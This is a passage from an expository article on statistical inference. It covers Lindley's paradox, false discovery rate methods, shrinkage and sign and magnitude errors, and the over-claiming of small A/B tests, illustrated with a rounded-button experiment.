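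*Discovering the Significance of 5 sigma* (2013) gives a starker example from particle physics. Physicists expect 1 event if there is nothing new and 10 if there is a new particle, and they count 10. The p-value is about 1 in 10 million, and the data strongly favour the particle. With ten times as much data, they would expect 10 events without the particle and 100 with it. A count of 31 would have about the same p-value as before, but it is much closer to 10 than to 100, and the data would strongly favour the null hypothesis of no new particle.

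This is a version of Lindley's paradox, also called the Jeffreys–Lindley paradox, after the statisticians Dennis Lindley and Harold Jeffreys. It usually concerns effects of unknown size, where the experimenter has to spread the probability over a range of possible effects. For p-values below 0.1, Aust and colleagues use an approximation that goes back to Jeffreys:

**Bayes factor for the null hypothesis ≈ 3·p·√n**

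A p-value of 0.05 from 100 effective observations favours the null hypothesis by 1.5 to 1, and the same p-value from 40,000 favours it by 30 to 1. At about 44 effective observations, a p-value of 0.05 favours neither the null hypothesis nor an effect. A p-value of 0.005 from 100 effective observations favours an effect by 6.7 to 1.

The 30 to 1 figure depends heavily on the approximation's assumption that effects, where they exist, are typically about as large as the standard deviation of individual observations. With 40,000 observations, p = 0.05 means an estimated effect of about a hundredth of a standard deviation, far smaller than the approximation assumes. An experimenter who expected effects of that size from the start, as someone testing small changes to a website might, would get a Bayes factor of about 2 in favour of an effect.

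Two papers raise related doubts about the Jeffreys-Lindley paradox. *Objective Bayesian approach to the Jeffreys-Lindley paradox* (2020) constructs priors (assumptions about which effect sizes are likely) that do not depend on sample size, and with these the paradox vanishes. *On the Jeffreys-Lindley's paradox* (2013) objects that it makes little sense to hold the test statistic fixed while the sample grows without limit. If an effect exists, the statistic grows too, and p-values head towards zero, so a p-value near 0.05 in a huge experiment counts against a large effect.

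### Objections to the bound

The figure of 2.46 depends on which alternatives count as reasonable. Sellke and colleagues compare several classes of effect for normally distributed data:

| Possible effects, if the drug works | Largest Bayes factor for an effect at p = 0.05 |
|---|---|
| Spread in a normal curve around zero | 2.1 |
| Any symmetrical spread with a single peak at zero | 2.4 |
| Any symmetrical spread around zero | 3.4 |

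They regard the last class as much too large because it includes the case where every working drug has an effect of exactly one size, up or down. Colquhoun's simulations assume a single effect size, so they give 76% for a base rate of 10%, slightly below the supposed minimum of 79%.

An even more generous assumption is that a scientist predicted both the direction and the exact size of the observed effect. The Bayes factor at a two-sided p of 0.05 would then be 6.8, and at a base rate of 10% the null hypothesis would still have a 57% chance of being true. No alternative hypothesis gives a factor near 16, or near the 19 to 1 that "95% likely to be real" implies.

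A more serious objection concerns the probability that the calculation assigns to the null hypothesis, that the effect is exactly zero or very close to it. In 1987 George Casella and Roger Berger argued that this probability is far too high in most discussions. They wrote that researchers don't run experiments they expect to fail half the time, and that few would give the null hypothesis even a 10% chance. Colquhoun (2019), in *A response to critiques of ‘The reproducibility of research’*, answers that most bright ideas turn out to be wrong. He calculates that the prior probability of an effect would have to be 87% for a false positive risk of 5% at p = 0.05, and he doubts that a journal would accept a paper that openly assumed this.

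That exchange is about the size of the lump, which is simply 1 − s. It leaves the Bayes factor untouched.

Removing the lump at zero changes much more. Suppose effects are instead spread smoothly and widely around zero, so that the only question is whether an effect is positive or negative. Aust and colleagues explain that the one-sided p-value then roughly equals the probability that the true effect runs in the opposite direction from the observed one. A drug that beats the placebo with a two-sided p of 0.05 would have about a 2.5% chance of being worse than the placebo. Berger (2003), who helped derive the bound, agrees that p-values and Bayesian probabilities conflict mainly when the null hypothesis is precise, and that they are often similar for one-sided questions.

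So the same p-value can go with a 79% chance that the drug does nothing and with a 2.5% chance that it does harm. These are probabilities of different things, and they rest on different assumptions about what drugs are like. Putting a lump of prior probability on exactly zero effect seems reasonable for a pharmacologist screening compounds, most of which do nothing detectable, but it is harder to defend when comparing two established treatments that surely differ a little.

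The lump of prior probability doesn't have to sit at exactly zero, which few real effects may ever be. Berger and Delampady (1987), in *Testing Precise Hypotheses*, examined when a point at zero can stand in for a small interval around it. Sellke and colleagues report that the approximation is good if the interval extends less than a quarter of a standard error to either side. With 100 observations, effects of up to 1/40 of a standard deviation can count as "nothing". With 40,000, the limit is 1/800, and an experimenter who would also dismiss larger effects needs a different analysis.

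## The false discovery rate across many tests

The calculations so far needed a base rate from outside, which critics could always dispute. Researchers who run many tests at once can avoid this problem by limiting the share of false findings in the whole batch, which doesn't require knowing the base rate, or by estimating the base rate from the batch itself.

### The error rates of a batch

Suppose a researcher runs a batch of tests and declares R findings, of which V come from useless ideas. *Controlling the False Discovery Rate* (Benjamini and Hochberg, 1995) defined the false discovery rate (FDR) as the expected value of V/R, its average over many repetitions of the whole batch. V/R counts as zero when a batch has no findings.

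Most corrections for multiple testing at the time limited the chance of even one false finding, which statisticians call the family-wise error rate. The simplest, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests, so in a screen of 1,000 drugs each would need a p-value below 0.00005. Such a strict limit makes sense if a single error would ruin the conclusion, as when a doctor will pick one treatment from several that beat the standard. A company screening chemicals can accept a few false leads, as long as they aren't too large a share of the chemicals that go on to the next phase.

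For the 1,000 drugs of the earlier example, with a base rate of 10%, 80% power and a threshold of 0.05, the error rates are very different:

| Quantity | What it measures | Value |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | Share of useless drugs that come out significant | 5% |
| False positive risk | Chance that a significant result comes from a useless drug | 36% |
| False discovery rate | Expected share of false findings in the batch's list | 36% |
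| Family-wise error rate | Chance of at least one false finding | Almost 100% |

The false positive risk and the FDR match here because the batch is large. If the pharmacologist tests a single drug from the same pool, V/R is 1 when the result is a false positive, which has a 4.5% chance (0.9 × 0.05), and 0 otherwise. The FDR is therefore 4.5%, while the false positive risk is still 36%. The FDR is lower because it also averages in the 87.5% of cases in which the result is not significant.

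Storey (2003), in *The Positive False Discovery Rate*, proved that the two quantities are equal if we leave out the batches with no findings. This holds for batches of any size, as long as the tests are independent, the threshold is fixed and the ideas are drawn at random from one pool.

Even specialists can confuse the false discovery rate with the share of all tests that produce false discoveries. Hagar and Stevens (2023), in *Design of Bayesian A/B Tests Controlling False Discovery Rates and Power*, write that roughly 20% of A/B tests run at a 5% significance level result in false discoveries. The 20% is an estimate, for a commercial testing platform, of the share of significant results that are false.

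### The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure

Benjamini and Hochberg's procedure takes a list of p-values and a tolerable false discovery rate, q, and returns a list of findings. Here are ten p-values, sorted from smallest to largest, with q set at 5%. The limit for each p-value is q times its rank, divided by the number of tests.

| Rank | p-value | Limit | Within limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | Yes |
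| 2 | 0.004 | 0.010 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.016 | 0.015 | No |
| 4 | 0.019 | 0.020 | Yes |
| 5 | 0.034 | 0.025 | No |
| 6 | 0.041 | 0.030 | No |
| 7 | 0.046 | 0.035 | No |
| 8 | 0.31 | 0.040 | No |
| 9 | 0.58 | 0.045 | No |
| 10 | 0.84 | 0.050 | No |

The researcher starts at the bottom and moves up until a p-value falls within its limit, which happens at rank 4. That result and everything above it count as findings. They include the p-value of 0.016, which misses its own limit, because it wouldn't make sense to leave out a stronger result and keep a weaker one. The procedure therefore gives four findings, compared with seven p-values below 0.05 and two that pass the Bonferroni correction.

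The rule needs no base rate because a researcher with a whole batch of results can count the significant ones, while the formula for the false positive risk needs the base rate and the power to predict that number. Useless ideas produce p-values of 0.019 or less 1.9% of the time, so even if all ten ideas were useless, the researcher would expect only 0.19 false findings at that cutoff. There are four findings, and 0.19/4 is just under 5%. The number of useless ideas is still unknown, so Benjamini and Hochberg use the largest it could be, which is the total number of ideas tested. They show that their rule amounts to choosing the most lenient cutoff at which the ratio of expected false findings to all findings is at most q.

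The cutoff therefore adapts to the batch. For the 1,000 drugs, it is a p-value of about 0.002, and the list will contain about 39 working drugs and 2 useless ones. The Bonferroni correction would find only about 10 of the working drugs. If half of the drugs worked, the cutoff would rise to about 0.017, even if the pharmacologist didn't know that this pool was better, and the list would contain about 330 working drugs and 8 useless ones.

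Benjamini and Hochberg proved that if the tests are sound and independent, the FDR is at most q times the share of ideas that are useless, no matter which ideas work or how well. With q at 5%, the limit is 4.5% for the original drugs and 2.5% for the better pool. Benjamini and Yekutieli later extended the proof to tests with a certain kind of positive dependence, in which, roughly, a low p-value for a useless idea tends to come with low p-values in other tests.

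Their own example was a trial of two clot-dissolving treatments in 421 heart attack patients, which compared 15 outcomes. The trial reported lower mortality with one treatment (p = 0.0095). That p-value is above the Bonferroni threshold of 0.0033, so the mortality result is not significant under that correction. It is significant under the new procedure, where the p-value is the fourth-smallest of the 15 and has a limit of 0.013. The example fits the 1995 theorem imperfectly, because the 15 outcomes come from the same patients and can hardly be independent.

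### What the guarantee leaves out

An FDR of 5% is an average over all the findings, so a particular finding can have less than a 95% chance of being real. On average, under 5% of the 41 drugs on the pharmacologist's list are useless, but a drug whose p-value only just makes the cutoff has about a 14% chance of being useless.

Storey stresses that the share of false findings in any given batch can exceed q, since the procedure limits only the long-run average. The extreme case is a batch of homeopathic pills identical to the placebo. With q set at 5%, the procedure declares no findings in 95% of such batches. In the other 5% it declares at least one, so the FDR is exactly 5% even though every finding is false. In a less extreme case, if the FDR is 10% but only half of all batches produce any findings, an average of 20% of the findings in those batches will be false.

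The guarantee also doesn't apply to favourites that a researcher picks from the list. If the pharmacologist takes forward only the five drugs with the most exciting effects, any share of those five could be useless.

### Estimating the base rate from the batch

Benjamini and Hochberg allowed for the worst case, in which every idea is useless. That is too pessimistic for a batch with many working ideas, so Storey estimated the number of useless ideas instead. Useless ideas are equally likely to produce any p-value, which puts about half of their p-values above 0.5. Ideas that work rarely produce p-values that high. Doubling the number of p-values above 0.5 therefore gives roughly the number of useless ideas.

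Suppose a company has run 200 tests, and 80 of them have p-values above 0.5. Useless ideas have p-values above 0.5 half the time, so about 160 of the ideas are useless and the base rate is about 20%. About 8 of the 160 (5%) should have p-values below 0.05 by chance. If 24 results are below 0.05, about a third of them are false. The other 16 come from the 40 ideas that work, so the average power is about 40%. Benjamini and Hochberg's worst case, in which all 200 ideas are useless, would give 10 false results instead of 8.

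These figures are rough. With 160 useless ideas, the number of p-values above 0.5 typically varies by about 6 in either direction, which moves the estimated number of useless ideas by about 13. The estimate also tends to be too high, because a few ideas that work give p-values above 0.5. Counting only p-values above 0.8 and multiplying by five would reduce this bias, but the estimate would be noisier because it would rest on fewer results.

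Storey and Tibshirani (2003), in *Statistical significance for genomewide studies*, applied the method to breast tumours from women with mutations in one of two genes, BRCA1 and BRCA2. They compared the activity of 3,170 genes between the two groups and estimated that 67% of the genes did not differ. At an FDR of 5% they identified 160 genes as different, compared with 88 using the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. The extra genes come entirely from using the 67% estimate. If only two-thirds of the genes do not differ, a list with an estimated FDR of 7.5% under the older procedure has an FDR of 5%.

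### From the list to the single result

Storey's q-value is the smallest FDR at which a result would still make the list. In Storey and Tibshirani's data, the gene with the eighth-smallest p-value is MSH2, at 0.00005. About 2,120 of the 3,170 genes (67%) have no real difference in expression, and about 0.11 of them would be expected to have a p-value that small by chance. Dividing 0.11 by the eight genes that do gives MSH2 a q-value of 0.013. The 159th gene, with a p-value of 0.0036, has a q-value of 0.049.

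MSH2's q-value of 0.013 estimates the share of false positives in the whole list of genes down to MSH2, including seven with stronger evidence. As Storey and Tibshirani warn, it does not mean that MSH2 itself has a 1.3% chance of being a false positive. In their published totals, 80 genes have q-values up to 0.03, of which about 2.4 should be false positives, and 160 have q-values up to 0.05, of which about 8 should be. So about 5.6 of the 80 genes in between, or 7%, should be false positives, although none of them has a q-value above 5%.

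The local false discovery rate is the chance that a particular result came from a useless idea. Efron (2008), in *Microarrays, Empirical Bayes and the Two-Groups Model*, estimates it by treating a batch of tests as a mixture of useless and working ideas and looking at results within a narrow range. His example is a study of 6,033 genes in 50 healthy men and 52 men with prostate cancer. Seventeen genes had results between 3.1 and 3.3 standard errors above zero. If 93% of all the genes are unrelated to the cancer, we would expect 2.68 of those unrelated genes to fall in that range by chance. The local rate for the seventeen genes is then 2.68/17, or about 16%. A smoothed curve through all the data, which depends less on one small count, gives 24%.

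The false discovery rate for a whole list differs from the local rate in the same way that "below 0.05" differs from "equal to 0.049", but here both rates are estimated from the observed results instead of an assumed effect size and base rate. In the prostate data, the local rate at a cutoff in the far tails is about twice the rate for the list of results at or beyond that cutoff. In *Rejoinder*, a reply to commentators, Efron (2008) endorses using the rate for the whole list to decide what to report and the local rate to show how certain each entry is.

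Efron reports the genes with a local false discovery rate below 20%, a cutoff he admits is subjective. If at most 10% of genes matter, passing requires a Bayes factor of at least 36, which turns odds of 1 to 9 into 4 to 1. Only 51 genes pass, although about 422 (7% of 6,033) should have real effects. The study was too small to separate the rest from noise. Efron expects that repeating the study would produce a different list of about 50 genes that barely overlaps with the first, even though most of the effects on both lists would be real.

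The local rate applies to a single result, so a company can weigh it against the costs of one decision. Basu and Berman (2024), in *Ranking by Lifts*, propose this for A/B tests, where some changes cost much more to introduce than others. Their method picks the changes with the highest expected profit while limiting the share of switching costs spent on useless changes, instead of the share of findings that are false.

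### Where the estimates go wrong

The most serious disagreement is about tests that depend on each other. Storey and Tibshirani argued that genes act together in small groups, and that the effect of such local dependence disappears as the number of genes grows. Efron analysed the same breast cancer study and disagreed. In theory, the results for useless genes should form a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, but the middle of the actual curve was much wider, so more useless genes than expected would lie far from zero. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure with q at 10% found 107 genes with the theoretical curve and none with a curve fitted to the middle of the data. In a study of HIV patients, where the middle was narrower than the theoretical curve, the same change raised the number from 22 to 180.

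Part of the excess width may come from unrecorded differences between the women, since their mutations weren't randomly assigned. Randomised experiments avoid that problem, but Efron shows that correlation between results can by itself make the curve too wide or too narrow, even if every p-value is sound. He simulated 3,000 correlated results, of which 300 were real, and applied the procedure with q at 10%. The average share of false findings was 9.1%, close to the target, but the share in each run depended strongly on how wide the curve was, so a researcher with one batch can't count on being near the average.

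Benjamini and Yekutieli also devised a correction that holds under any kind of dependence. It divides q by the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/m, where m is the number of tests. For ten tests the sum is 2.9, and only one of the four findings in the list above remains significant. Tests within a single A/B experiment are often dependent, because companies track several measures of the same users' behaviour. Hagar and Stevens call independence unrealistic for many such tests, and choose sample sizes and thresholds using simulations that include the dependence.

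Selective reporting does more damage than dependence because it removes the results that the methods rely on. Suppose the company with 200 tests kept records of all 24 significant results but only half of the others. It would see 40 p-values above 0.5, estimate that 80 ideas were useless, and conclude that 4 of its 24 significant results were false, when the true figure is about 8. If it kept only the significant results, all 24 would pass the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure at an FDR of 5%, because the limit for the largest of 24 p-values is 0.05, which they all meet.

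Researchers can also select among analyses of the same data. In *The stable false discovery rate*, Ramdas (2026) reanalysed 7,129 gene measurements from 38 leukaemia patients in 120 defensible ways, changing the test, the treatment of weak measurements and the share of patients included. With q at 10% throughout, the analyses produced between 178 and 951 findings, and only 66 findings appeared in every analysis. The guarantee holds for any analysis chosen beforehand, but not if the researcher picks the smallest of several p-values or reruns the analysis until the list looks good. Ramdas proposes running all the analyses and weighting each finding by how consistently it appears. In a separate group of 34 patients, 51% of the findings in the top quarter of the weight scale held up, against 5.5% in the bottom quarter.

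Storey's method also counts most ideas with tiny effects as useless. An idea whose effect is so small that the test detects it 10% of the time has a p-value above 0.5 about 42% of the time, compared with 50% for a useless idea, so the method would count about 83 of 100 such ideas as useless. The base rate it estimates is better read as the share of ideas with effects large enough for these tests to detect, and larger tests of the same ideas would give a higher base rate.

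Finally, a batch can mix good and bad sources of ideas. Suppose 100 of the drugs come from a team whose ideas work half the time, and 900 from an automated search in which 10 work:

| Source | Working and significant | Useless and significant | Share false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team | 40 | 2.5 | 6% |
| Automated search | 8 | 44.5 | 85% |
| Both | 48 | 47 | 49% |

The 49% is not the rate in either source. *Simultaneous inference* (2008) shows that the combined rate is always a mixture of the separate rates, and that if each source's list has the target rate, so does the combined list. It is therefore safe to analyze the sources separately, although each analysis has fewer results from which to estimate its base rate. If a source is too small to analyze separately, Efron's odds adjustment helps. Suppose a gene has a local false discovery rate of 40% in a batch where 10% of genes matter, but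 biologists had given this gene an even chance beforehand. Its prior odds are nine times higher, so the odds that it is real rise from 1.5:1 to 13.5:1, and the chance that it is false falls to 7%. People can again dispute the prior probabilities, but only for the genes that somebody wants to single out.

### Streams of experiments

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure needs the complete list of p-values, but a company that tests website changes all year has to decide on each change when its test ends. Dean Foster and Robert Stine started work on this problem in 2008 with alpha-investing. Under LOND, a later rule, the experimenter fixes a series of shares that add up to no more than 1, such as 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and 1/20. The threshold for each new test is q times that test's share, times one more than the number of findings so far.

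With q at 5%, the threshold for the first test is 0.025. For the second it is 0.0083, or 0.017 if the first test produced a finding. By the tenth test it is 0.0005 with no earlier findings and 0.0023 with four. A run of failures makes the threshold for the next test stricter, much as a low base rate should make a reader more sceptical. A company whose ideas seldom work can end up with thresholds that hardly any test will meet. *Online multi-layer FDR control* (2025), which deals with drug screening, describes LORD, another rule that adjusts the thresholds after each discovery.

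LOND's guarantee requires independent or positively dependent tests. Xu and Ramdas (2023) point out in *Online multiple testing with e-values* that this is hard to ensure in a stream. Experiments that run at the same time share users, holidays affect all of them, and analysts often reuse old data. An earlier version of the rule allows any dependence but has much stricter thresholds. Xu and Ramdas avoid the stricter thresholds by replacing p-values with e-values, which are non-negative measures of evidence that average at most 1 if the idea is useless. The Bayes factor of 10 from the five-pair trial is an example. A test produces a finding when its e-value reaches 1 divided by its threshold, so a threshold of 0.0023 requires an e-value of about 435. This guarantee holds under any dependence, and certain e-values also let the experimenter look at the data continuously and stop at any time.

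*Always-On Experimentation* (Sandoval, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) extends the rule to experiments that never end, in which a company adds new versions as they are ready and removes those that do badly. Each version gets its threshold when it enters. Its e-value then grows or shrinks with each visitor, like the wealth of a gambler who keeps betting that the version is better than the current one. The experimenter can use past results, but not future ones, to decide when to add or remove a version.

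They tried this on 18 months of headline tests from the media site Upworthy, with about 634 versions a month, in simulations where they knew the true effects. The FDR stayed below the 5% target, while testing without correction gave a rate about ten times as high. The method found about 1,900 real effects, within 30% of what an experimenter who knew the true effects would find. It found noticeably fewer when it didn't raise the thresholds after each finding. But the proofs treat all visitors as random draws from one unchanging population, a strong assumption for an experiment that runs through holidays and news events.

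## When no effect is exactly zero: wrong signs and exaggerated sizes

Every calculation so far has sorted ideas into those that work and those that are useless. Some psychologists object that hardly anything has an effect of exactly zero. If they are right, almost every idea counts as one that works, so the base rate is close to 100% and the formula gives a false positive risk close to zero. But a significant result can still mislead people about an effect's direction or size.

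### The objection

A theory in physics usually predicts a number, so more precise measurements make its test harder to pass. A theory in psychology usually predicts only a direction, such as one group scoring higher than another. In *Theory-Testing in Psychology and Physics*, the psychologist Paul Meehl (1967) argued that more precise measurements make this kind of test easier to pass. If two groups always differ at least slightly, a powerful enough study will find a significant difference, and even a worthless theory will have predicted its direction about half the time.

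Suppose that 10% of theories are true, that true theories always predict the right direction, and that studies are large enough to detect every difference. A theory passes if the study finds a significant difference in the predicted direction. Every true theory passes, and so do half of the worthless ones, because they get the direction right by chance. Passing doubles the odds that a theory is true from 1:9 to 2:9, which is an 18% chance. If the true difference were exactly zero for every worthless theory, only 2.5% of them would pass, and the chance would be 82%.

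Meehl later called the null hypothesis "quasi-always false" in *Theoretical Risks and Tabular Asterisks*. Jacob Cohen took up the argument in *The Earth Is Round (p < .05)*, where he mocked researchers for "adjusting for a nonexistent alpha error" when they use the Bonferroni correction and its relatives. If no null hypothesis is true, there are no false positives to prevent, and the correction only reduces power. The blog site Science 2.0, which quotes Cohen's remark, gives the example of a country's chocolate consumption and its number of Nobel prizes, which are bound to be correlated at least slightly.

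That example compares existing groups, where the objection is strongest. Countries that eat more chocolate also differ in wealth, climate and schooling, so an exact tie would be a coincidence. In a randomised experiment, a coin toss decides who gets the treatment, so the groups differ in the long run only if the treatment itself does something. A homeopathic pill that is identical to the placebo has exactly zero effect compared with the placebo.

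Still, most changes that people bother to test probably have at least a small effect. Serlin and Lapsley, in *Rationality in Psychological Research*, answered Meehl with a "good-enough principle" that researchers should decide beforehand which differences are too small to count, and test whether the effect lies outside that range. Ideas can then still be divided into those that work and those that are useless, with "useless" meaning "too small to matter". But the test's power and the share of ideas that count as working both depend on where researchers draw the line. An A/B test with 80% power to detect a 2% improvement has about 11% power to detect a 0.5% improvement.

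Another reply is that researchers rarely care whether an effect is exactly zero. Replication Index's *The Earth is Flat* (2019) points out that nobody would study the heights of men and women and conclude that they differ without mentioning who is taller. We may know in advance that a difference exists, but we often don't know its direction. On this view, a false positive is a significant result that points the wrong way.

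### Replacing the two groups with a spread

Suppose a company has tested many changes to its website, and their true effects on the share of visitors who buy something centre on zero with a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points. About two-thirds of the changes therefore change that share by less than 0.3 points in either direction, and about 95% by less than 0.6. The company tests a new change and sees an improvement of 1.0 points, with a standard error of 0.5. The result is two standard errors from zero, so the p-value is about 0.046.

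A true improvement of 1.0 would be more than three standard deviations out, so the change probably did something smaller and had some luck. If the effects follow a normal curve, the best estimate is the observed improvement multiplied by a weight:

**weight = spread² / (spread² + standard error²)**

Here the weight is 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.25), or 0.26, so the best estimate of the improvement is 0.26 points, down from the 1.0 the company saw. Statisticians call this reduction shrinkage. The remaining uncertainty also has a standard deviation of about 0.26 points, so there is an 85% chance that the effect is positive and about a 0.2% chance that it is as large as 1.0.

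The spread of past effects now does the work of the base rate. The same result, +1.0 with a standard error of 0.5, would mean something different at other companies:

| Standard deviation of true effects | Best estimate | Chance that the effect is positive |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 points | 0.04 points | 65% |
| 0.3 points | 0.26 points | 85% |
| 1 point | 0.80 points | 96% |
| 3 points | 0.97 points | 98% |

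A company learns almost nothing from this result if its changes hardly ever matter, but can take it nearly at face value if it makes bold changes. The bottom row is close to the 97.5% that follows from assuming that every size of effect is equally likely beforehand. *Understanding statistics for biomedical research through the lens of replication* (2025) makes this assumption, which for the company would mean that an improvement of 50 points was as likely as one of 0.1.

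Lindley's paradox doesn't arise here, because there is no lump of probability at zero. Suppose the company instead ran a test with 25 times as many users, which cuts the standard error to 0.1, and saw an improvement of 0.2 points. The p-value is again 0.046, but the estimate shrinks only to 0.18, and the chance that the effect is positive is 97%. The larger test makes the company surer of the direction, though the effect is small.

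This formula assumes that true effects follow a normal curve, so it shrinks very large estimates too much if a company's record includes rare but very large effects.

### How errors of sign and size grow

Someone without a record of past effects can still ask what a significant result from a given test would look like if the true effect had a plausible size. Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, propose two measures for this. The Type S (sign) error rate is the share of significant results that point the wrong way. The exaggeration ratio, or expected Type M (magnitude) error, is the average size of the significant estimates divided by the true effect. Their example of 80% power and their formulas give the following, for unbiased estimates that follow a normal curve:

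| True effect, in standard errors | Power | Significant results with the wrong sign | Average exaggeration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8 | 80% | about 1 in a million | 1.1 times |
| 2 | 52% | less than 0.01% | 1.4 times |
| 1 | 17% | 1% | 2.5 times |
| 0.65 | 10% | 5% | 3.7 times |
| 0.25 | 6% | 24% | 9.7 times |

The exaggeration comes from the significance threshold, which requires an estimate to lie at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true effect is only one standard error, every significant estimate is at least 1.96 times the true size. Whenever power is below about 50%, every significant estimate overstates the size of the effect, even if the researchers do everything properly. Many call this the winner's curse, after auctions in which the winner tends to be the bidder who most overestimated the prize. Sign errors are common only at much lower power, because chance must outweigh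 the true effect and then push the estimate past the threshold on the other side.

Gelman and Carlin apply this to a study of 2,972 Americans in which the most attractive parents had a girl as their first child 56% of the time, against 48% for everyone else. The 8-point difference had a p-value of 0.015, which implies a standard error of 3.3 points, so only differences of more than 6.5 points could have been significant. But in earlier research on the ratio of girls to boys, differences are usually around 1 point or less, and Gelman and Carlin expected any effect of beauty to be well under that. If the true difference were 1 point, 19% of significant results would have the wrong sign, and significant results would exaggerate the difference by a factor of 8 on average. If it were 0.3 points, 40% would have the wrong sign, and the average exaggeration would be a factor of 25.

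If the researcher had used the observed 8 points to calculate power, the study would have looked adequate, because every significant estimate from a small study is large. So the assumed effect has to come from outside the study. Published estimates are a poor source for the same reason, and Gelman and Carlin advise trying a range of smaller values.

Lakens (2025) doubts that researchers need these measures in *Type S and M errors as a "rhetorical tool"*. He calls the sign error "conceptually incoherent" because it only removes the possibility of a zero effect from the calculation. *Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors*, which he wrote with colleagues, recommends testing against a minimum effect that matters and reporting the critical effect size, the smallest estimate that could have been significant. In a reply below Lakens's post, Gelman says he still recommends the calculations to people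 who select results by significance, but seldom does so in his own work.

The critical effect size is easier to defend because it needs no guess about the true effect. In the study of parents it is 6.5 points, which alone should have worried anyone who knew the earlier research. But it doesn't show how wrong the estimate probably is, because working that out requires some assumption about the true effect.

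### What thousands of clinical trials look like

Medicine has enough trial results to replace such assumptions with data. Van Zwet, Schwab and Senn (2020), in *The statistical properties of RCTs and a proposal for shrinkage*, collected the main result of 23,747 randomised trials from the Cochrane Database of Systematic Reviews. They divided each estimated effect by its standard error to get its z statistic. A z statistic is the true effect, measured in standard errors, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. Removing that noise from the spread of the z statistics therefore gives an estimate of the spread of the true effects.

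To do this, they modelled the z statistics as a mixture of four normal curves centred on zero and subtracted 1 from the variance of each. One curve, for example, covers 30% of the trials and has a standard deviation of 2.40. Subtracting 1 from its variance of 5.76 leaves 4.76, so the true effects in that group have a standard deviation of about 2.18 standard errors.

The median trial had only 13% power to detect the true effect of its treatment, and about 12% of trials reached 80%. Low power doesn't necessarily mean the researchers miscalculated, because they usually aim for 80% or 90% power to detect a benefit worth having, and many treatments do less than they hoped.

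Van Zwet, Gelman and colleagues (2023), in *A New Look at P Values for Randomized Clinical Trials*, used 23,551 of these results to work out what a p-value has typically meant:

| p-value | Median exaggeration | Right direction | Same-size repeat significant in the same direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 to 0.1 | 1.74 times | 91% | 26% |
| 0.01 to 0.05 | 1.56 times | 95% | 37% |
| 0.005 to 0.01 | 1.41 times | 98% | 48% |
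| 0.001 to 0.005 | 1.35 times | 99% | 58% |
| Below 0.001 | 1.16 times | almost 100% | 86% |

Estimates with p-values just above 0.05 are exaggerated too, so ignoring the threshold doesn't remove the problem. Overestimates are common wherever noise is large compared with the effects, and selecting significant results makes the exaggeration worse.

The 95% in the second row and the 63% of drug results with p-values between 0.01 and 0.05 that were false count different things. Here, a treatment with a negligible benefit counts as having the right direction, though a pharmacologist would call it useless. The method also assumes that effects are spread smoothly, with no cluster at exactly zero. In a single trial, a treatment that does nothing produces much the same results as one that does almost nothing, so these data can't show how many treatments are useless. They can show that an estimate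 with a p-value just under 0.05 is usually too large.

Van Zwet, Schwab and Senn propose correcting for this by shrinking the estimate from each new trial. Their mixture implies multiplying an estimate with a p-value of 0.05 by about 0.63, and one four standard errors from zero by about 0.81. These factors shrink estimates much less than the 0.26 for the website change, because effects in medical trials are larger compared with the noise.

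This approach treats a new trial as a random draw from the database, and the authors expect objections. Some statisticians reject any borrowing from unrelated trials, while others would want to use what is known about the particular treatment. The results also depend on the reference class, the group of past ideas that supplies the record. *A proposal for informative default priors scaled by the standard error* (2020) uses only 178 late-stage (phase 3) trials against a placebo. In that group, a barely significant estimate needs dividing by only 1.15, and the chance that its sign is wrong is about 3%, compared with about 7% under the mixture for all trials. A more favourable record is to be expected, since treatments that reach phase 3 have usually shown some promise already.

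The record may be distorted if researchers publish mainly their significant results. *Empirical Bayes learning from selectively reported confidence intervals* (2025) deals with this selection. For one published estimate, 2.2 standard errors from zero, it finds at least a 90.7% chance that the sign is right.

### The rounded buttons

In 2023 the *Journal of Consumer Research* published an A/B test by Dipayan Biswas, Annika Abell and Roger Chacko in which rounding the corners of square buttons raised clicks by 55%. *Power Analysis is Essential* (Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues, 2026) reports that the test covered 919 visits to a startup's website. Visitors clicked the "Contact Us" button in 32 of 445 visits to the version with square corners (7.19%) and in 53 of 474 visits to the rounded version (11.18%). The p-value was 0.037, or 0.049 with a standard correction for small counts.

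Kohavi and colleagues found this implausible, as they did the 337% improvement claimed for another web page, because they had seldom seen a change raise any measure by more than two or three percent. Before they had any results of their own, they asked practitioners to guess the effect of rounding the corners. Among the 87 who had worked on more than ten A/B tests, the median guess was 0.1% and the highest was 8.2%.

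For 80% power to detect a 2% improvement, the test would have needed about 516,000 users per version. With fewer than 500 visits per version, it had only 3% power. If 10% of ideas work, 1,000 such tests would produce 3 true wins and 22.5 false ones, a false positive risk of 88%. A significant win would therefore raise the chance that the idea works from 10% to only 12%.

Assuming a spread of true effects instead of two groups gives much the same result. The standard error was about 26% of the original click rate. If the true effects of such changes have a standard deviation of 1%, the estimated improvement falls from the claimed 55% to about 0.08%, and the chance that rounding the corners helps at all is 53%. The critical effect size was about 52%, so any significant improvement in this test had to be at least that large, whatever the true effect of rounded corners.

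Error Statistics' *How not to turn power on its head* (2026), a post on the philosopher Deborah Mayo's blog, objects to the idea that a test provides poor evidence of effects it has low power to detect. She holds that if a test seldom gives a significant result when the improvement is 2%, a significant result is a reason to think the improvement is larger. That is right if we consider only the data. A significant improvement was about 18 times as probable if rounding raised clicks by 55% as if it raised them by 2%, so the data favour a huge effect. But huge effects from such changes are far rarer than one for every 18 small ones, so a small effect or none is still more likely.

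Kohavi and colleagues then ran three much larger tests, one on the website of the American theme park SeaWorld Orlando and two on the websites of Obs and Obs-BYGG, which belong to the Norwegian retailer Coop. They fixed the length of each test in advance.

| Test | Users or visits | Increase in clicks | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 919 | 55% | 0.037 |
| SeaWorld Orlando | 2.9 million | 0.16% | 0.20 |
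| Obs-BYGG | 2.3 million | 0.29% | 0.60 |
| Obs | 2.0 million | 0.73% | 0.09 |

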